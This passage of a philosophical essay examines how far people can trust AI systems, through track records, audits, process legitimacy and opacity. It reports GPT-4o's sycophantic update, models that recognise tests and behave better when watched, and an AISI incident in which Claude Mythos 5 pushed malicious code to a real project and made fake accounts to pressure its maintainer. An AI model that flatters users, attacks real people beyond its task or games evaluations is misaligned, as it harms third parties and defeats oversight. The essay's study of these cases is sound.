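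A track record can mislead when the model changes without its users knowing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Its pre-release test results had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically tracked flattery. Users who trusted ChatGPT that week because of months of good answers were relying on the record of earlier versions, and the updated model had almost no record of its own.

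A chatbot's mistakes are also distributed differently from doctors' mistakes. If 1,000 doctors are each wrong about 3% of questions, but not the same ones, then about 30 of them will be wrong about any given question, and a patient who gets a wrong answer will usually discover the disagreement by asking a second doctor. If 1,000 patients ask one chatbot the same question, most of them will get the same answer, so when it is wrong, it is wrong for nearly all of them, and asking it again won't help much.

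Goldman's analysis of agreement shows how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose that source X asserts some claim H and source Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of H by

P(Y asserts H, given that X asserts H and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X asserts H and H is false).

If Y blindly follows a guru, X, then Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement therefore adds no evidence that X is right, however reliable X is. The same is true if Y agrees only 80% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to agree when X is right and when X is wrong.

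A second company's chatbot doesn't simply repeat the first one's answers, but the two may have learned from many of the same texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models each picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The patient who consults a second chatbot therefore gains something, but probably less than she would from a pharmacist who looked the question up independently.

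### Models that recognise a test

A record is also a poor guide if the source behaves differently when someone is checking. Some recent models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much trouble this causes evaluators. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.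 AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of whether better information would have stopped it. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, when asked directly, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

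Mythos 5's answers to questions about the maintainer would have given far too favorable an impression of what it would do. The last result also shows how easily a small test can miss a problem. If the true rate was 12%, as three in 25 suggests, a test of five samples would have turned up no attacks more than half the time.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in this experiment, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test of its conduct. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to be confident in the results. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the incident on two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because the environment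 was indeed simulated, Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. In separate tests of whether models would undermine safety research, AISI could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed the models' behaviour.

This kind of awareness weakens the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 60 of 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5%. Evaluators can't make even this correction unless they know how often the model recognised the test, and its reasoning may not show this.

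Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Mythos 5 apparently thought nobody was real when it attacked real targets, and some models say they are in a simulation during ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. These experiments give evaluators a reason to make test questions look like the ones patients ask, although they all involve long hacking tasks and don't show that a chatbot answers a pharmacist's test questions more carefully than a patient's.

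### An audit of products in use

Testing the products people actually use, on questions about recent events, avoids several of these problems. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC did this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists then assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they gave enough context.

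They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. ChatGPT still named Francis as pope after his death, an answer that would have been correct a few weeks or months earlier. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

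The 45% figure can include true answers that were badly sourced, so it is not an error rate. The 20% figure is more relevant to a reader who only wants to know what happened. The broadcasters chose the questions, so neither figure measures the share of bad answers across everything users ask. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because AI assistants use their journalism and compete with them for audiences. Journalists in so many countries probably didn't invent thousands of faults, but they may have been strict about attribution. The models behind these products have changed several times since, so the percentages no longer describe the current ones.

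### What better measurement can repair

Good measurement can address much of this without requiring anyone to understand how the model works. Evaluators can write new questions after the model's training has ended, keep them secret and replace them regularly. Before running tests, developers can announce which ones they will report, and then publish every result with the setup and exact model version, as ARC Prize did with its two scores. A published record can also include separate figures for rare kinds of question, the number of checks behind each figure and the number of questions the system declined to answer.

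Models that can detect when they are being tested are a harder problem. The most promising solution may be to check a random sample of answers the system has already given to real users, because it was not being tested when it gave them. Such a sample also contains the questions people really ask, in their own words and with their own omissions. The main drawback is privacy, since someone has to read what patients wrote.

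A hospital could build a modest track record by having its pharmacists check ten randomly chosen AI answers a day. If they found no mistakes in a year's 3,650 checks, they could put the error rate below 0.1%. But they would have seen only three or four examples of any kind of question that makes up a thousandth of the total, and they couldn't use this method for questions whose answers nobody can check. If the developer replaced the model, the pharmacists would have to start counting again, and they would know to do so only if the developer told them.

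## What a legitimate process adds

The hospital's pharmacists could not quickly build a track record for rare questions or for a replacement model. They could still find out how the developer makes the system, who pays for the testing and what happens when somebody reports a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether a good process matters only because it makes right answers more likely, or whether people are owed one even when it doesn't.

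### The parts of a legitimate process

Process legitimacy has six main parts:

- openness: the people who run a source publish where its answers come from and how they produce them;
- independence: nobody with a stake in an answer controls what it is;
- contestability: people affected by an answer can challenge it and get somebody to reconsider it;
- correction: a successful challenge changes the answer, including for people who ask later;
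- answerability: a named person or organisation has to answer for mistakes;
- a say for those affected: they help to set the rules, such as how cautious a drug chatbot should be.

A source can have some of these without the others. A company could publish every source its chatbot uses and never read a complaint. Openness also comes in degrees. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes between disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, and adding ways for people to criticise it. A developer that releases 400 pages of technical documentation has done the first, but perhaps not the other two.

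Much of the list has a basis in the work of the philosopher of science Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) and elsewhere. Longino argues that data alone never determine which theory is right. If patients on a certain drug often have kidney failure, that supports the claim that the drug causes it only given further assumptions, such as that doctors don't prescribe the drug mainly to people whose kidneys are already weak. Scientists who all share such an assumption may never notice it. Longino's solution is criticism from people with different points of view, and she sets four conditions for a community in which criticism is effective. The community must have recognised forums for criticism. It must do more than tolerate dissent, and its beliefs must change over time in response. It must have public standards for judging which criticisms are relevant. And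 its members must have equal intellectual authority, so that consensus does not result from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters.

The first three conditions correspond fairly closely to contestability, correction and openness. Equality of authority supports both independence and a say for those affected. Longino allows for differences in training and past record, so people need not count equally on every subject. None of the four conditions requires a named party to answer for mistakes. Scientists may not need one when they criticise each other's theories, but a patient whose kidney has been damaged by a mistake needs someone to answer for it.

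### Process as evidence of accuracy

According to the evidential claim, a good process matters because it is a sign of reliability. Longino's argument gives one reason to expect this link, since outside critics can expose assumptions that insiders share. AIDS activists, for example, challenged the way medical researchers ran clinical trials. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, uses this case to argue that expert knowledge is often unfinished, so answering outsiders' criticism can improve the science even when the critics understand it poorly at first.

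A calculation shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose a hospital knows that a new AI system is either 95% or 70% accurate and thinks the two equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the system is 95% accurate by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. Now suppose that auditors examined the developer's process before anyone tested the system, and their findings raised those odds from even to 9 to 1.

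| Right answers, with no mistakes | Chance that it is the 95% system, without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 94% |
| 4 | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 99.98% |

The audit is about as strong evidence as seven right answers. It adds a great deal when the hospital has seen only two right answers, but almost nothing once it has seen 20. A mistake counts for more than a right answer because it divides the odds by six, so two mistakes would more than cancel the audit.

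Process evidence therefore matters most when the record is short, as it is for new models and rare kinds of question. If the hospital's pharmacists had checked only four answers to some rare kind of question and all four were right, the audit would raise their confidence from 77% to 97%, provided the auditors had looked at how the developer handles such questions.

The 9 to 1 figure assumes a very good audit, one that a 95% system is nine times as likely to pass as a 70% system. That would be true if nine in ten of the 95% systems passed and only one in ten of the 70% systems did. If six in ten of the 70% systems passed, the audit would raise the odds to only 1.5 to 1, about as much as a single right answer would.

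The silent oracle and the open committee both have long records, with 99% accuracy for the oracle and 90% for the committee. On ordinary drug questions, the committee's admirable process therefore adds almost nothing to what its record already shows, and the evidential claim gives no reason to prefer it. But neither source has a record on a drug that came on the market last month. If a patient asks about that drug, nobody can find out what the oracle's answer is based on, so being able to check whether the committee has read the trials is a reason to give the committee more weight than usual, though it's hard to say how much.

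### What people are owed when accuracy is equal

The independent claim is that process matters even between equally accurate sources, because people are owed reasons and recourse. To test this, suppose engineers replace the oracle with a device that is right exactly as often as the committee, even after the committee has corrected the mistakes that people point out. A patient deciding at home whether to take two drugs seems to lose little by asking the device instead of the committee. But the source matters a lot to a patient whose insurer relies on the answer to refuse to pay for a treatment. Unlike the device, which only answers "no", the committee gives her a reason, and she can object to it and expect a reply.

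In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) explains why being right does not by itself give anyone power over other people. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, and some may reasonably doubt that a supposed expert is one.

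Estlund argues that a democratic decision has authority because it came from a procedure that tends to get things right, a view he calls epistemic proceduralism. If only fairness mattered, countries could replace elections with coin tosses, which cost much less and give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result, since nobody has any. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the verdict was wrong, and neighbours should not punish someone the jury acquitted. Within limits, a verdict binds them even when it is mistaken, but it would not if juries did no better than chance. The procedure need only be the most accurate of those that all reasonable points of view can accept, even if a more accurate one exists. It gives people a moral reason to comply, but Estlund says it may not give them a strong reason to believe the decision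 was correct.

This seems to favour giving the committee official standing even over the original, 99% accurate oracle. But Estlund is mainly thinking of people who claim to know what is just, and nobody can publish a score for them that everyone would accept. The oracle has such a score, and a patient who had seen it and trusted the pharmacists who compiled it would find it hard to deny that the oracle knows more about drug interactions than the committee does. So Estlund's theory might allow a public body to use the oracle for factual questions about drug interactions, and the case against doing so would have to rest on the oracle's failure to give reasons and hear objections.

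Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008) gives process a larger role. Estlund supposes that a correct decision exists independently of the procedure. Peter thinks this makes continuing dissent look like error, when dissenters may be drawing attention to something others have not understood. She builds instead on Longino's four conditions, and holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from deliberation that treats people fairly, both politically and as sources of knowledge. This test uses no outside standard of correctness. She also argues that deliberation, unlike a coin toss, helps people learn from each other and work out what they want and which problems need solving.

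*Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes*, a 2016 contribution to a debate about democracy, argues that purely procedural theories of legitimacy fail and that Peter's version cannot escape the problem. This objection is plainly right about drug interactions, because fair discussion can't make a dangerous combination safe. But Peter's theory was meant for political decisions, and it is much more plausible when the question is how large a risk an insurer should accept to save money. People with different values can reasonably disagree about that, as they can about how an AI model should behave when its users disagree.

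The independent claim is therefore convincing for decisions that one party imposes on another, but weak for beliefs. It also doesn't settle how much accuracy people should give up for reasons and recourse. The committee makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the original oracle makes 10. If patients appealed and the committee corrected 80 of its mistakes without changing any correct answers, it would be left with 20 mistakes to the oracle's 10. Appeals work for refused payments because the insurer can pay later. They do much less for someone whom a drug combination has already harmed, so recourse is a better substitute for accuracy when mistakes are reversible.

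A public body could combine the two by using the oracle's answers and appointing pharmacists to hear appeals. Patients would then have recourse and somebody to hold responsible, but they still wouldn't know the oracle's reasons. The pharmacists would also sometimes overrule the oracle when it was right.

### Procedure for show

A company can appear to have a good process without having one, for example by appointing an ethics board that never meets or a reviewer who approves everything. Such appearances may still persuade people. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) found that human oversight made people regard algorithmic decisions as more legitimate even where significant errors were likely.

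On the evidential claim, a procedure supports trust only if bad sources are less likely to have it than good ones. A certificate that nine in ten developers receive, whatever the quality of their systems, doesn't change the odds that a given system is reliable. Longino's demand for uptake suggests a better test, counting the answers that changed because someone objected. If the open committee had heard 500 serious objections and never revised anything, its hearings would be worthless as evidence, because a committee that is wrong 10% of the time ought to have found something to correct. A source can also game this test by inviting complaints about trivial matters and fixing those, and it takes someone who knows the subject to tell such fixes from serious corrections.

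### How openness can distort expert work

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that openness can make experts worse at their jobs. Public openness requires experts to justify what they do to people without their training. Many of their real reasons are ones outsiders can't understand, because the reasons take expertise to assess or rest on trained intuition. A skilled pediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that would be hard to describe in a report. Experts therefore feel pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can follow, and this pressure distorts what they say and do.

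The distortion can take several forms. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose criticism of transparency Nguyen develops, worried that experts may invent public reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. They may also avoid any action they can't publicly defend. At worst, they adopt the public measure as their own goal. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied on the share of donations that each charity spent on running costs. Low costs look like efficiency to a donor in a hurry, so charities competed to cut them until they could no longer afford enough staff to do their work.

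This objection supports judging sources by their records instead. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who compared monitoring fund managers by their yearly returns with asking them to explain their strategy. According to Prat, asking for explanations leads to worse results, because managers start doing what the client will find sensible instead of what they think will work. Moore points out that this advice has a limit, since nobody can wait to see how far the sea has risen by 2100 before deciding whether to trust climate scientists.

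Nguyen would keep transparency, because it also exposes corruption and bias. He thinks it does less harm when the overseers are experts who understand the work, although even experts in neighbouring specialties misunderstand each other. On this view, the open committee would publish its full evidence mainly for other pharmacists, and it would remain almost as independent, correctable and answerable as before. But a patient who wants to challenge a decision still needs a reason she can follow, so some of the pressure Nguyen describes will remain in decisions about individuals, and is probably worth accepting.

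### How openness can mislead the public

Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. On his account, a lay person who accepts a scientific claim assumes that claims that meet scientific standards deserve acceptance, and that scientific institutions work well enough for this claim to have met them. Openness can undermine her confidence in the institutions if she has a naive idea of how good science works.

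His main example is climate science. In 2009, shortly before an international climate summit, a large collection of emails between climate scientists became public. In one, a scientist wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline", and in another he wrote of keeping papers he disliked out of an official report. Many readers saw proof of fraud, but Moore writes that closer inspection revealed nothing like fraud and little out of the ordinary. John thinks scientists speaking to such an audience may gloss over complications and claim more precision than they have, if this leads people to true beliefs. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading.

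Some of his premises have support. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises public trust while openness about bad news lowers it, though it recommends teaching people that science is fallible, not lying to them. But well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it, as Moore observes, and it doesn't help with people who are already suspicious. It also depends on experts judging correctly what others can bear to hear. In a 1961 survey that Moore cites, about 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients that they had cancer, some because of unfounded fears of suicide. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that experts may lie or hide things to keep the public's trust.

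If a chatbot's developer felt free to overstate the system's confidence for patients' own good, patients and hospitals could learn nothing from its stated confidence or the published account of its methods, so they also could not use its process as evidence. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, adds that John assumes people rank scientific institutions above their competitors. She argues that honesty and openness matter most for institutions that cannot count on such a ranking. AI companies, which compete with doctors and reference books to be believed, are presumably in that position.

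Moore proposes relying on intermediaries, or "trust proxies". Few people read the climate emails carefully, but a British parliamentary committee investigated them, and others could rely on its findings. Similarly, a patients' association could read the audit of a drug chatbot on its members' behalf. Moore concedes that people still have the problem of choosing their proxies well. Still, finding one trustworthy association seems easier than interpreting an audit, and relying on proxies is a better response to John's example than concealment is.

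### Procedures that protect mistakes

A respected procedure can also prolong a mistake. Suppose the open committee wrongly declares a combination of drugs safe. A doctor who follows the advice has a complete defence if a patient is harmed, but one who suspects the mistake and departs from the advice will have to justify herself alone. Most doctors will therefore follow the advice, and the better the committee's reputation, the longer the mistake may last.

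The procedure may even reward failure over success. The US State Department rates other countries on how well they combat sex trafficking. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose study Nguyen summarises, the ratings rely heavily on arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating may fall. Anyone can check the conviction figures, but checking them more carefully would not reveal this problem.

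Estlund's distinction between complying and believing helps a little, because a doctor can follow the committee's rule for now while saying publicly that she thinks it is wrong. Peter's defence of dissent gives the committee a reason to listen to her. Making the named party answer for what happened to patients, as well as for whether everyone followed the rules, is a more effective protection. That requires someone to keep a track record of the committee's mistakes.

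### Why each ground needs the other

A track record is itself the product of a process. The oracle's 99% is only as reliable as the pharmacists who marked its answers. If they worked for the oracle's manufacturer, or marked doubtful answers as correct, the figure would be much weaker evidence. A person who says she trusts the oracle only for its record also trusts the pharmacists to be independent and willing to correct mistakes.

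In 2009 Larry Sanger, who helped to found Wikipedia and later became one of its critics, made an argument of this kind against admirers who thought Wikipedia had shown that people could do without experts. If they tried to prove it reliable by asking experts to assess a sample of its articles, the survey could convince only people who already trusted the experts' judgment of what is true, so it couldn't show that experts are dispensable. The survey might well confirm that Wikipedia is accurate, but anyone relying on the result would still have to trust the people who did the scoring.

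Evaluating a process also depends on track records. The audit in the earlier calculation counted as much as seven right answers only because better systems were nine times as likely to pass it, and nobody could know that without comparing the records of systems that passed and systems that failed. Without such a comparison, an audit rests on a theory about what makes sources reliable. Longino's theory is a good one, but well-designed procedures sometimes work less well than expected.

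Some records can be scored without an expert, so this is not a vicious circle. In Goldman's eclipse example, anyone standing in the street can see whether the prediction came true. A hospital can likewise count how many patients return with internal bleeding before and after it starts to follow its pharmacists' advice, and a clear fall would be some evidence that the pharmacists know their subject. The hospital can then rely on them to score a chatbot, and use the scores to find out which audits are worth paying for. On questions that no later event settles, the scorers have little to rely on except each other's judgement.

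## Reliable systems that nobody can see into

Nobody can follow how most of the AI systems people consult today reach a particular answer, even if the developer publishes its training methods, its test results and every complaint it receives. Computer simulations raised the same problem well before chatbots existed, and philosophers of science were already arguing about whether this opacity matters when the answers are usually right.

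### What opacity is

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2004, 2009) called a process opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. Often that person could find out, as a loan applicant could if a bank disclosed its secret formula. Humphreys called opacity "essential" when no human could know all the relevant elements because the process is too fast and complex for human minds. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) applies the idea of essential opacity to many machine-learning models, which are opaque even to their developers.

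Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that anyone who has a neural network can inspect all the numbers in it and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. But it isn't clear from inspecting the numbers what they mean. When a conventional program miscalculates a dose, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but a network has no line that deals with patients who have weak kidneys. Some tools estimate which parts of an input influenced an output. Duede warns that they show only how the model responds to particular inputs and don't explain in general when it will fail.

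### Durán's computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán thinks people can be justified in believing such a system without seeing into it (*Beyond Transparency*, 2026). He contrasts this view with the idea that justification has to come from the system's inner workings. His example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical papers and databases. In 2020 researchers used it to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Defenders of transparency would justify believing the result by showing how the system reached it. For instance, they could use its map of links between drugs, genes and diseases, on which baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells.

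Computational reliabilism, which Durán developed partly with Nico Formanek, applies Goldman's process reliabilism to computers. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it, meaning a system whose outputs are true, or scientifically sound, most of the time. Durán sorts the evidence that a system is reliable into three families of "reliability indicators":

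- technical performance, such as accuracy, validation against independent data and the handling of errors;
- scientific practice, meaning whether the system's categories and assumptions fit established knowledge, and whether people who know the subject helped to build it;
- the social construction of reliability, meaning the debate, replication and criticism through which a community comes to accept or reject the system's outputs.

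The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, failed on technical performance because its makers did not test its software thoroughly. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows why local expertise matters. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. The drug baricitinib went through the kind of debate that Durán includes under social construction. Other researchers objected that it could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as herpes. The team that proposed it largely accepted this, added new functions to the system and continued its research.

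Of the three families, only technical performance concerns how well the machine does. The other two concern who built it, what they knew, whether outsiders can object and whether their objections change anything. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes social construction as practices that make reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible over time", which is close to a definition of process legitimacy. So the theory, though it seems made for the silent oracle, requires much of the open committee's procedure around the oracle, but not the reasons behind each answer.

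Durán treats process only as evidence of accuracy, because his subject is what people may believe, not what they are owed. In his view, no single indicator is decisive and the importance of each varies with context. He concedes that he has no full account of how to weigh them when they conflict. This is a large gap, because the hard cases are those in which a system scores well but looks suspect in other ways.

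### The classifier that scored 0.95

Durán's main example is such a case. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained four programs to sort ID photos of Chinese men into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of their 1,856 photos, 730 showed men wanted by the police or convicted in court, and 1,126 showed other men and came from the internet. The best program scored 0.9540.

The program's score of 0.95 was an area under the curve (AUC), though Durán takes it to mean that the program classified about 95% of the faces correctly. An AUC of 0.95 means that, given one "criminal" photo and one "non-criminal" photo picked at random, the program will rate the "criminal" one as more criminal 95% of the time. It classified 89.51% of single photos correctly. Labelling every man "non-criminal" would have achieved 61%, because that group made up 61% of the set.

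Wu and Zhang's program flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the others, but these rates don't give the chance that a man it flags is a criminal. Wu and Zhang (2016) calculated that chance in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, putting China's crime rate at 0.36%. Among 10,000 men, the program would flag about 32 of the 36 criminals and 697 innocent men, so a flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They used this result to calm their critics and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the program.

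Even the 4.39% holds only if the program had learned something about criminals. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) argues that it probably hadn't. All the "criminal" photos came from the police and all the others from the web, so any difference between the two sources, however slight, matched the labels perfectly, and a neural network will find such differences. Wu and Zhang had cropped the photos to the face and added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the best program was still right about 77% of the time. When they shuffled the labels at random, the programs did no better than chance. That test shows that the two sets of photos differed, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang admit that they couldn't control for social class, and suspect that their programs would have done worse if they had.

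The answer key was also faulty. Some of the "criminals" were only suspects, and Wu and Zhang later called it a serious oversight to treat convictions as the truth. Bowyer and colleagues doubt that a correct key could exist. They imagine five photos of one man: before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, after his conviction and after his release. To label them, a developer has to believe either that some men are born with criminal faces or that a face changes at one of these moments.

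Looking inside the program would not have helped much. Wu and Zhang looked for the features that distinguished the two groups and reported that the criminals' upper lips were on average 23% more curved and that the angle from the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller. These measurements made the finding seem more scientific but did not fix its flaws. Critics suggested that the program had merely learned to tell smiling men from unsmiling ones.

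Durán concludes that nobody would be justified in believing the program's verdicts, however accurate, because it had no connection with what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. That seems too strong. If the program kept sorting men correctly when all the photos came from one source and the labels were right, its verdicts would be evidence, and scientists would want to know why it worked. The better objection is that nobody had measured its accuracy at the task its name described. People couldn't tell this from the score alone. They needed to know about cameras, datasets and criminal justice, and they needed the methods that Wu and Zhang had published.

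### Trust among scientists who use opaque models

Ordinary criticism exposed the face classifier as bad science, but Koskinen's worry is about good science. A medical paper may depend on a statistician, a geneticist and a radiologist, none of whom could check the others' work. Many philosophers, following John Hardwig, hold that such collaboration needs trust in something like Baier's sense. Scientists have to count on colleagues to be honest and careful, and to answer for what they do. This account also covers instruments, as long as somebody understands them, because a biologist who can't explain her microscope can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that when a model is essentially opaque, there is no such person to trust, so the chain of trust breaks. She accepts that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use these models, but objects that it deals only with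 reliance and ignores responsibility.

One of her examples is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and his colleagues, that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster whatever else is in it. No developer chose this behaviour, and even the people who discovered it could not fully explain it.

Jakob Ortmann's reply, *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, as an example. Ortmann argues that scientists need compelling evidence that the model is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly, but don't need to trust anyone who understands it. AlphaFold2 suits this argument well because its main test is blind. The organisers of a contest called CASP ask teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so a program cannot have memorised the answers.

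These good results do not extend to everything AlphaFold2 produces. The program also estimates how accurate each prediction is, and Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, of the University of Reading, report a gap between these estimates and the measured quality. In the 2022 contest, its estimates varied even for models of protein complexes that were about equally good. A program's record also does not carry over to its successor. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, warns that AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules, tends to repeat its training data and makes egregious mistakes.

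In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) disputes Koskinen's assumption that people can take full responsibility only for what they fully understand. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although nobody fully understands the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take full responsibility even for their own conclusions. Peters adds that her view risks excusing the companies that build opaque systems. He is right about that, and his examples show that responsibility can be based on control and supervision. But Koskinen is still partly right, because a developer can promise to pay for damage from behaviour that nobody foresaw but cannot vouch beforehand that it won't occur.

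*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's untested predictions are scientific knowledge, and accepts that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. To allow for this, it draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to the community and depends on the role a result plays there.

### Why past success may not be enough

Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on opaque models, but denies that past success alone is enough. Developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data. Several models can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in use, because each has learned different patterns that happened to fit the data. The test doesn't show which model learned the right ones. It can also miss rare events. In many fields unusual cases are so varied that even a large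 test set contains only some of them, and a model that handled those may still fail on others.

Duede thinks that with other sources, scientists have grounds besides the track record itself for deciding how far to trust it. A Geiger counter works because radiation sets off an electrical discharge in a gas, and the laws of physics guarantee that it will do so again. A simulation follows equations and methods whose limits mathematicians know. A human expert has reasons that other experts can examine. An opaque model offers none of these, so Duede puts his hopes in new methods of studying models by observation and experiment, which he considers promising but immature.

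People relied on mercury thermometers long before they could explain why mercury expands, and Duede accepts this because the same physical process was at work every time. A neural network is just as regular, in that the same calculation always gives the same result. But nobody can assume that the pattern it learned will still hold in the next hospital or for the next kind of protein.

Ortmann and Duede therefore disagree less than they seem to. Ortmann asks for reliability in a given context, and Duede's objection is about how to tell where that context ends. Biologists have a reasonable idea of which proteins resemble those AlphaFold2 was tested on. The patient with the two drugs doesn't know whether her question resembles those a chatbot was tested on, and she can't learn that from its overall score.

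### Reliable for whom, and for what

People act on what they take a machine's output to mean, so their interpretation matters as well as the machine's reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a rescue robot that labels what it sees, for example "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door. A developer who knows that the system can be 100% confident and wrong will look again. Because the same output leads to a reliable belief in the developer and an unreliable one in the novice, Schmidt and Blatt want to assess the person and the machine together.

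They also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays may count as knowing it if little depends on it, but not if a mistake would be disastrous. Other philosophers would say she knows just as much in both cases but has more reason to check when the stakes are high. Both views lead to the same practical advice for a police officer using the robot to map radiation.

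Ordinary users can't judge any of this alone, so Schmidt and Blatt would have independent certifiers do it. The certifiers would need a list of the system's main parts, its important design choices and the problems its developers expect. This is much less than an explanation of each output, but it means computational reliabilism still requires some transparency.

Ferrario and colleagues likewise judge the human and the AI system as a team, from the viewpoint of a patient who has to live with the result. They cite a review of more than 100 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues, in which people with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the person or the AI working alone. Somebody therefore has to test the team itself, even if the person and the AI each perform well separately.

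### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for putting accuracy before explanation. London points out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Good trials showed that these drugs work, and London thinks patients should want the same kind of evidence about AI systems. Plausible but wrong explanations can do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that such beats lead to cardiac arrest. A trial found that patients taking the drugs died at a higher rate than patients who weren't.

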